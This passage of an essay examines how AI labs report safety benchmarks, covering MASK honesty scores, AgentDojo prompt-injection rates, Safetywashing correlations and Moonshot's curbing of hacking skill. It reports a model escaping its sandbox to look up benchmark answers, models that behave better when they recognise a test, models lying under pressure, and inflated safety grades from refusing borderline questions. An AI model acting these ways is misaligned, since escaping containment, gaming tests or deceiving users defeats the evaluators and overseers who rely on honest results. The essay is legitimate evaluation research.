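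The difference is large, but part of it comes from how labs report safety. Labs report results on a few shared capability benchmarks but have no standard set for safety, so a lab may test refusals thoroughly with its own questions and still leave the StrongREJECT entry empty. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the gaps do not necessarily mean labs ignore responsible AI. Labs run internal evaluations, pay people to attack their models and test for alignment, but seldom publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

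Developers publish even less safety information about AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, found no evaluation information for most of them. Seven, all from large frontier companies, were covered by system cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Only four had a card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The other cards described the underlying model. This is a poor substitute because a model that is harmless in conversation may behave differently once it can spend money or delete files.

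The survey also checked each product for eight kinds of safety information. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had all eight, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had one each. Disclosure doesn't measure safety, though. Eight of the 30 agents, including Claude Code, had known incidents or reported security concerns, and a company that investigates and publishes more will tend to have more known problems.

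Complaints about missing measurements also come from outside the AI field. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, nobody appears to be planning to measure systematically how leading models respond when a user asks for help with an act of terrorism. Refusal is one of the easier properties to test, and researchers have published several benchmarks for it. The complaint is about the lack of regular measurement across the leading models, which somebody would have to pay for after each release.

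Public evaluators, like the labs, mostly leave safety out. Stanford HAI notes that the best-known ones, including Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena, devote the vast majority of their evaluations to reasoning, programming, mathematics and handling images. Safety leaderboards do exist. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compares how well models' safeguards withstand attack, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, grades companies on their safety practices. So some safety properties lack attention even though they already have tests and rankings.

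### Social bias

Social bias is a good test of the neglect argument because researchers have had benchmarks for measuring it for years. BBQ, from 2021, consists of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In a typical scene, a grandson and a grandfather are outside a shop, and the question is which of them had trouble using a phone. The scene gives no hint, so the right answer is that one can't tell, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. A program can easily mark the answers, and publishing the questions does little harm.

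BBQ came from New York University, and Samuel Bowman was the last author of both BBQ and GPQA. Both are multiple-choice tests that are cheap to run and came from a respected academic group. GPQA Diamond became the favourite benchmark of Western developers, while BBQ appeared in none of the 2025 announcements in the count. Neither the creator's reputation nor the ease of marking can explain this difference.

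BBQ's age may explain some of its neglect, since most benchmarks in the announcements were no more than about three years old. But MMLU is older and still ranked tenth. Leading models may also have little room left to improve on BBQ. Creators would normally respond by writing a harder version, as they did with MMLU, but labs would have to want it.

The most likely reason is that a good bias score attracts few customers. Someone choosing a programming assistant will pay for a model that fixes more bugs, but probably not for one that does better on BBQ. A bias score can also embarrass a lab, because people who would be impressed by 92 percent on a science test may ask about the other 8 percent on a bias test. The same concern may have led labs to leave prompt injection out of their announcements, since a company selling an agent would rather not tell buyers how often attackers take control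 of it.

Bias is also harder to define than BBQ's format suggests. Stanford HAI attributes the lack of standard scores partly to the importance of context, since a fairness measure that suits hiring may not suit medical diagnosis. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2017 result by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showing that reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict.

Suppose a bank's model flags loan applicants it predicts will default. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. In each group, the model catches 80 percent of the defaulters, and 80 percent of its flags are right. In group A it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, so it wrongly flags 20 percent of the 50 reliable applicants. In group B it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, or 5 percent of the 80 reliable applicants. A reliable applicant in group A is therefore four times as likely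 to be flagged, even though flags are equally accurate in both groups. As long as the groups default at different rates, no imperfect model can make all three percentages equal across the groups.

Ranking models by fairness on a leaderboard would require choosing one definition of fairness and ignoring its conflict with others. That is a serious objection, but it applies less to a narrow test like BBQ, which measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. Labs could report BBQ scores without settling what fairness means.

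These comparisons weaken the claim that labs neglect safety because it lacks suitable benchmarks. Factual accuracy and social bias both have tests that are cheap to run and have checkable answers, but the popular one, SimpleQA, measures factual accuracy, which buyers want. Two properties are too few to establish a rule, and OpenAI's authorship of SimpleQA surely helped it spread. Still, the comparisons suggest that even after a university group creates a good safety benchmark, somebody else has to give labs a reason to report it.

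### Secrecy and behaviour under test

Labs may also withhold some results because the details are dangerous. A public test of whether a model can help build a weapon might need to include correct instructions as an answer key. Criminals could also use detailed results to choose a model.

Evaluators can publish scores while keeping the questions secret, however. Government evaluators in the United States and Britain tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, by having it attack a simulated company network. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. These figures let readers compare models but give attackers little practical help.

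This kind of testing shifts influence away from universities. An academic group can write a benchmark like BBQ on a small budget and publish it online, but it can't easily maintain secret attack networks, obtain unreleased models or guarantee that dangerous answers won't leak. For the most hazardous properties, the tests that matter to labs may come from governments, a few specialised organisations and the labs themselves.

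A model may also behave better when it can tell that somebody is testing it. Suppose model A gives harmful help in 10 percent of real cases but recognises 80 percent of test questions as tests and behaves perfectly on those. Its measured failure rate is 0.2 × 10, or 2 percent. Model B fails in 4 percent of real cases and never recognises a test, so it scores 4 percent and looks twice as dangerous as A. A public safety leaderboard would rank A above B, even though B is safer in real use. Capability tests have less of this problem, because a model can't solve a hard equation just by recognising that it is being tested.

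Models can also find ways around a test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping from a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment for testing, and looking up a benchmark's answers online. If labs distrust public safety scores for such reasons, they might sensibly study a model's behaviour closely instead, which would explain missing scores without any neglect. But readers can't tell from a missing score whether a lab studied its models carefully in private or did nothing.

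### Moonshot's lower score

In October 2026, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and disclosed that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking, an unusual example of safety work. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised, but kept the general programming material.

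The company measured the effect on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the earlier model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, from above DeepSeek's to below it. This fits Moonshot's stated reason, that it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do in cyberattacks. Removing the knowledge makes sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can strip out trained refusals and the company can't recall the files.

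Moonshot therefore accepted a lower score for the sake of safety, although no public safety leaderboard rewarded the choice. Its agent had tied for last place in the 2025 survey of safety information, so the case also shows how little published documents reveal about a company's work.

The sacrifice was limited, though. The model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3 that it would have made without the cuts, and the lost points had little commercial value because they came from an in-house test that buyers don't use to compare products. The model stayed competitive on the results customers look at. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* opens with results on 14 tests of programming, science and office work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public programming benchmark, the model scored 65.7 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

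Moonshot may have had political reasons for restraint too. About a week earlier, China had proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington, which had accused it in July of using banned chips. Neither fact shows that the company's stated reason was insincere, but both gave it something to gain from restraint that was unrelated to any benchmark.

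AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, later tested the model on three new simulated networks and found that, despite the cuts, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the Kimi model as the first with downloadable weights to reach that level.

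## What happens when a safety property gets a benchmark

Some safety researchers write benchmarks to change what labs work on. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside set out this strategy in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which they began drafting in 2022. They argue that metrics drive machine learning, so people who want to influence the field have to "define the metrics that correlate with progress" on the problems they care about.

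Hendrycks and Woodside also explain why most attempts to create a benchmark fail. A benchmark has to be easy to use, cheap to run, hard to game and connected to a real problem, and one serious defect can ruin it. If a benchmark has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of six such requirements, it has only a 26 percent chance of meeting them all. They recommend a single headline number, low scores at launch and no human judges. This is sensible advice for getting a benchmark adopted, but it favours safety properties that a program can score.

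### The SafeBench prizes

In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks with $250,000 in prizes from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Under the rules in *USD250K in Prizes*, benchmarks that were already public could not win. The competition received nearly a hundred entries. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly each entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to evaluate. They chose eight winners in April 2025.

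At least one frontier lab, xAI, reports results on half of the winners. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) includes three, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which it published under its new name, SpaceXAI, includes a fourth.

| Winner | What it tests | Prize | Grok models with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking, with tasks from professional contests | $50,000 | 4, 4.1, 4.20 |
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection against agents | $50,000 | 4, 4.1, 4.20 |
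| BackdoorLLM | Hidden triggers planted in a model | $50,000 | – |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | $20,000 | 4.5, 4.6 |
| BioLP-bench | Finding errors in biology lab protocols | $20,000 | 4, 4.1 |
| JailBreakV | Jailbreaks of models that handle images | $20,000 | – |
| Poser | Detecting models that fake good behaviour | $20,000 | – |
| SAD | A model's knowledge of its own situation | $20,000 | – |

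The prize probably had little to do with this, because Anthropic and the American and British safety institutes were already using Cybench when the Center announced the winners.

Three of the four benchmarks that xAI adopted measure dangerous skills, so a high score is a warning. They don't reward a lab for making its model safer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 53 percent of Cybench's tasks, up from 43 percent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that this did not substantially increase the risk, because the model "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities". If every lab reasoned this way, models could keep getting better at hacking while labs that only matched the frontier never reported a higher risk.

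xAI's choices may also owe something to Hendrycks personally, since he advises the company. He is a co-author of at least five of the tests in the Grok 4.20 card, including *Humanity's Last Exam* and MASK, a test of honesty. Anthropic's use of Cybench is therefore better evidence that a safety benchmark can spread on its merits.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A lab can raise its scores on some safety benchmarks without doing any safety work, because those scores go up whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, measured how common this was. The title is their word for presenting general capability gains as safety progress. The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are long out of date, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

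The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. That sum is a model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, this is

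ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models. A result of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

Here are five invented models, with two capability tests and two safety tests on which higher scores are safer.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Avoiding false claims | Resisting jailbreaks |
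|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −2 | 41 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 40 | −1 | 48 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 0 | 46 | 80 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 1 | 59 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 2 | 67 | 65 |

The ranking on avoiding false claims matches the capability ranking, except that B and C swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. On jailbreaks they add up to 26, so ρ is −0.30. A developer that turned model A into model E by making it bigger would probably have a much better score to advertise on the false-claims test, but not on the jailbreak test.

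*Safetywashing* reports these correlations for real benchmarks, again with higher scores meaning safer models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Science questions, meant for oversight research | 77.7% |
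| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first four tests correlated with capability at least as strongly as capability tests did with each other. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. They treated correlations below 40 percent as low. With only 26 models, correlations below about 40 percent are also hard to distinguish from zero, so the figures for jailbreaks and BBQ may not reflect any real relationship.

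The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model F always says it is 60 percent sure and is right 60 percent of the time, while model G always says 85 percent and is right 95 percent of the time. F is perfectly calibrated and G is off by ten points. But a common measure, the Brier score, adds a penalty for uncertain answers to the squared calibration error:

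F: 0² + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

G: 0.10² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575

A lower Brier score is better, and G wins because it answers more questions correctly. Across models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for calibration error alone. A creator who scores models on calibration error alone gives labs more reason to work on calibration.

A high correlation suggests that a benchmark gives labs little extra reason to do safety work, because they will get most of the improvement from work they already want to do. But a correlation across models cannot show why two scores rise together. The companies with the most computing power may also have the biggest safety teams, and their models could do well on both kinds of test for separate reasons. For TruthfulQA there is some evidence against this explanation, since the correlation was still 69.7 percent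 among base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Safetywashing* also acknowledges that a safety technique could work better on more capable models, in which case the correlation would be high because safety research had succeeded.

Users also benefit from safety gains that take the lab no extra effort. The researchers accept this, but recommend that safety researchers leave the problems scaling solves to scaling and work on those it leaves unsolved or makes worse.

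*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the analysis with newer models. Across 27 models from five families, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3 percent with factual accuracy but −59.9 percent with honesty. But *Overview*, an online guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's most capable model to date also beat its predecessors on essentially every safety measure. Results from one company can't separate the effect of scale from that of safety training. The guide also reports that the same model posed the greatest alignment-related risk, so better safety scores did not mean less danger overall.

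### MASK and honesty

MASK has the same lead author as *Safetywashing* and follows its advice to design tests whose scores won't rise with capability alone. It separates honesty (saying what one believes) from accuracy (believing what is true).

Each question concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press release. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two more questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. A model counts as lying if it contradicts its belief under pressure, but as honest if it is wrong about the poverty rate and gives the same wrong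 answer both times.

The published score is 100 percent minus the share of lies, so a model can also do well by dodging questions. A model that is honest in 60 of 100 cases, lies in 30 and dodges 10 scores 70, while one that is honest in 20, lies in 10 and dodges 70 scores 90. Scale AI's official leaderboard page, *MASK*, acknowledges that a model also gains when its beliefs are unclear. It puts the share of evasive or unclear cases at roughly 25 to 35 percent, so evasion did not yet dominate the ranking.

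| Date | Model | Honesty score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Grok 2 | 37.0 | Original |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4 | Original |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 57 | Original, public questions |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 (reasoning) | 51 | Original, public questions |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 73 | xAI's modified version |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4 | Run by Anthropic |
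| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 99.3 | "MASK-Rectified" |
| 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 98.1 | "MASK-Rectified" |

xAI went further than reporting the score. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company's 2025 risk framework set a limit of 50 percent on lies in MASK. This is the kind of influence that writers of safety benchmarks hope for, but the limit did not bind. A week later xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9 percent of cases, and argued that honesty under pressure mattered less in a programming tool.

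Grok 4.1 then lied in 49 percent of cases, just within the limit. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the model's true rate could have been above the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that honesty training reduced the rate at which the model lied, yet it reports a higher rate than for Grok 4. Both can be true if the model would have lied even more without the training.

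The later improvement is hard to interpret because xAI kept changing the test. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) uses "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. There is a case for this change, since about a third of the leaderboard's private questions ask a model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to write disinformation, and a model that complies may not be deceiving the person who asked. But xAI decides what counts as role-play, and it did not publish scores for the same model on both versions. The jump from 73 to 99.3 may therefore be due more to the change in marking than to any change in Grok.

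Anthropic's models score high but seem to have improved little since 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same guide, gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 89.1, Opus 4.6 90.3 and Mythos Preview 95.4. Claude Sonnet 4 had already scored about 95 on Scale AI's leaderboard in 2025, although on different questions. It came out in May 2025, two months after the MASK paper, so most of the work behind its honesty had probably begun before the benchmark existed.

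MASK's clearest effect so far is on research. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), for example, uses MASK to study ways of making models more honest by adjusting their internal signals. Labs report MASK scores, but these don't show that the benchmark made them work harder on honesty.

### AgentDojo and prompt injection

AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich and the start-up Invariant Labs, gives an agent 97 realistic tasks, such as handling email, and more than 600 test cases in which outside text is designed to take control of it. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition* explains that the benchmark measures usefulness as well as security. If it measured only security, a useless agent could get a perfect score by refusing to open any email.

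xAI publishes only the security half, the share of attacks that succeed. It was 2 percent for Grok 4, between 1 and 5 percent for the two versions of Grok 4.1, and 33 percent for Grok 4.20. Grok 4's result depended partly on protective instructions from the company, so the conditions may have differed, but the rise is far too large to be chance. The Grok 4.20 card nevertheless says that safety training greatly improved the model's resistance to attack. The section on robustness in the Grok 4.6 card covers jailbreaks and gives no AgentDojo score at all. xAI may have had a good reason to drop the test, but no rule required it to explain.

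At Anthropic, by contrast, resistance to prompt injection improved sharply. *Overview* reports that attack success rates fell from about 20 percent in earlier models to almost zero in Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying in July that Claude Opus 5 was the company's least injectable model yet, and that the result was "a bit buried in the system card". Cherny was more excited by it than by any of the model's other scores. Anthropic evidently worked on this property without making it a headline. It probably did the work because it sells agents that read untrusted web pages and email. So far, a company's own products seem to explain work on prompt injection better than a public benchmark does.

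### Hazardous answers and refusals

The most ambitious shared test of whether models give hazardous answers is AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024. It uses about 24,000 prompts in twelve categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Other models judge the answers. Each system gets one of five grades, mostly by comparison with reference models, so "Good" means the system is roughly as safe as the reference models.

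Customers dislike pointless refusals, so labs have a commercial reason not to refuse everything. But the grade counts only hazardous answers, so a lab could still raise its grade by refusing borderline medical or legal questions that deserve an answer. Stanford HAI also cites research in which making models safer made them less accurate.

xAI does not report AILuminate for Grok 4, 4.1 or 4.20. It uses several thousand questions of its own, and its experience shows the risk of relying on them. The Grok 4 card reported that the model answered 0 percent of harmful requests. Three months later, the company admitted that earlier cards had tested only the English prompts, although the set covered six languages. Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent across all of them. xAI deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, which an outsider could not easily have found because the questions were private.

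Results for Grok 4.6 show what a public test can add to a company's own. On the company's collection of jailbreaks, the share of attacks that worked fell from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5 to 0.04 percent for Grok 4.6. On StrongREJECT, the public test that few labs report, it rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. The company's collection may include harder attacks, and all of these rates are low. Still, a reader who saw only the company's test results would think the new model was safer in every respect.

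The Grok 4.6 card reports a check for excessive refusal on HackerBench, an internal test of hacking requests. The model complied with 6.9 percent of harmful or ambiguous requests, compared with 22.8 to 35.7 percent for three rival models, and refused none of the harmless ones. Reporting both numbers is good practice that other safety benchmarks could copy, but SpaceXAI wrote the test and chose the examples, and its own model came out ahead.

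### Should safety groups build capability benchmarks?

The Center for AI Safety warns against passing off capability gains as safety, but it helped make *Humanity's Last Exam*, one of the capability benchmarks that labs advertise most. *AISN #66* describes the leaderboards for text, images and risks on the center's website. Other organisations that worry about advanced AI also build hard capability tests.

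*Safetywashing* says that benchmarks serve both to set up a competition between developers and to provide information that can guide policy. Defenders of capability benchmarks care about the information. A government can hardly prepare for AI systems that do expert work if it learns how good they are only from the companies selling them. Critics worry about the competition, because a hard public test gives labs a target and sometimes practice material. OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath problems is the clearest example.

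A safety group that says its safety benchmarks change what labs do cannot simply claim that its capability benchmarks are harmless, but it can claim that they make less difference. In the earlier model of a lab's effort, a benchmark with a weight of 2 raised the effort on prompt injection by half, from 4 to 6. The same weight would raise the effort on programming by only a quarter, from 8 to 10. The extra effort is the same, but it makes more difference to a neglected property. Labs already have strong reasons to improve at mathematics and programming, so one more test probably speeds them up only a little. Even a small speedup counts against the benchmark for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

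The harm also depends on how the group publishes. If it releases the scores but keeps the tasks private, governments get most of the information and labs have less to train on. Creators can also attach a safety measure to a capability test that labs will run anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests, one of which measures overconfidence on *Humanity's Last Exam*. xAI also reports this measure, and its models' calibration error on the exam fell from 58 percent for Grok 4 to 19 percent for Grok 4.20.

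Scoring overconfidence on a popular benchmark is a good way to reach that benchmark's audience, but on a hard test, part of the improvement may come from greater capability alone. If a model always says it is 80 percent sure and gets 20 percent of the questions right, its error is 60 points. If the lab then improves the model enough to get 50 percent right, the error halves to 30 points, even though the model still says it is 80 percent sure.

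### Whom the remedies would move

Publication rules mainly affect academics. *Safetywashing* recommends reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, which a conference could easily require. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, offers a checklist for creators. These measures would improve the tests, but labs could still ignore or misuse them. BBQ, for instance, includes a set of questions with clear answers only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but according to *Safetywashing*, Google DeepMind presented results on those easier questions as a measure of safety. The study concludes that such norms are weak and that creators should build the protection into the scoring rule.

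Public funding could produce tests that no company wants to pay for. SafeBench's $250,000 was half the prize pool of *Humanity's Last Exam*, so there is room to spend more. Funding the people who use tests might influence labs more. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) proposes an open platform where Latin American universities and public bodies would publish tests and rerun them on each new model. Governments could then use the results to decide which systems to buy. A large public contract would give a lab a reason to care about a score that private customers overlook, though the proposal leaves open who would pay for the computing and upkeep.

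Third-party testing would stop labs from choosing the version and settings of a test, as xAI did with MASK, but it depends on access. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complains that even Anthropic now gives outside testers only days before a release. Static tests also miss much of what happens once people use a product, as *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues, so evaluators would also need access after launch.

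Publishing a bad safety grade may not be enough to make a company improve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades involve judgement. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four had fallen, three were unchanged and only Meta had risen. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

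Of these remedies, only legal duties can compel a lab, and they have already changed what labs write down. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says that it complies with California's transparency law, and the company updated it two days before that law took effect. Neither that law nor the code of practice under the EU AI Act requires a published score on a particular public benchmark, so a company can meet its obligations with tests that nobody else can repeat. Regulators could require a named test, run by an outsider under fixed conditions, with a second score for how the model handles harmless requests. They would need to replace the test regularly, because every lab would have a strong reason to train for it.
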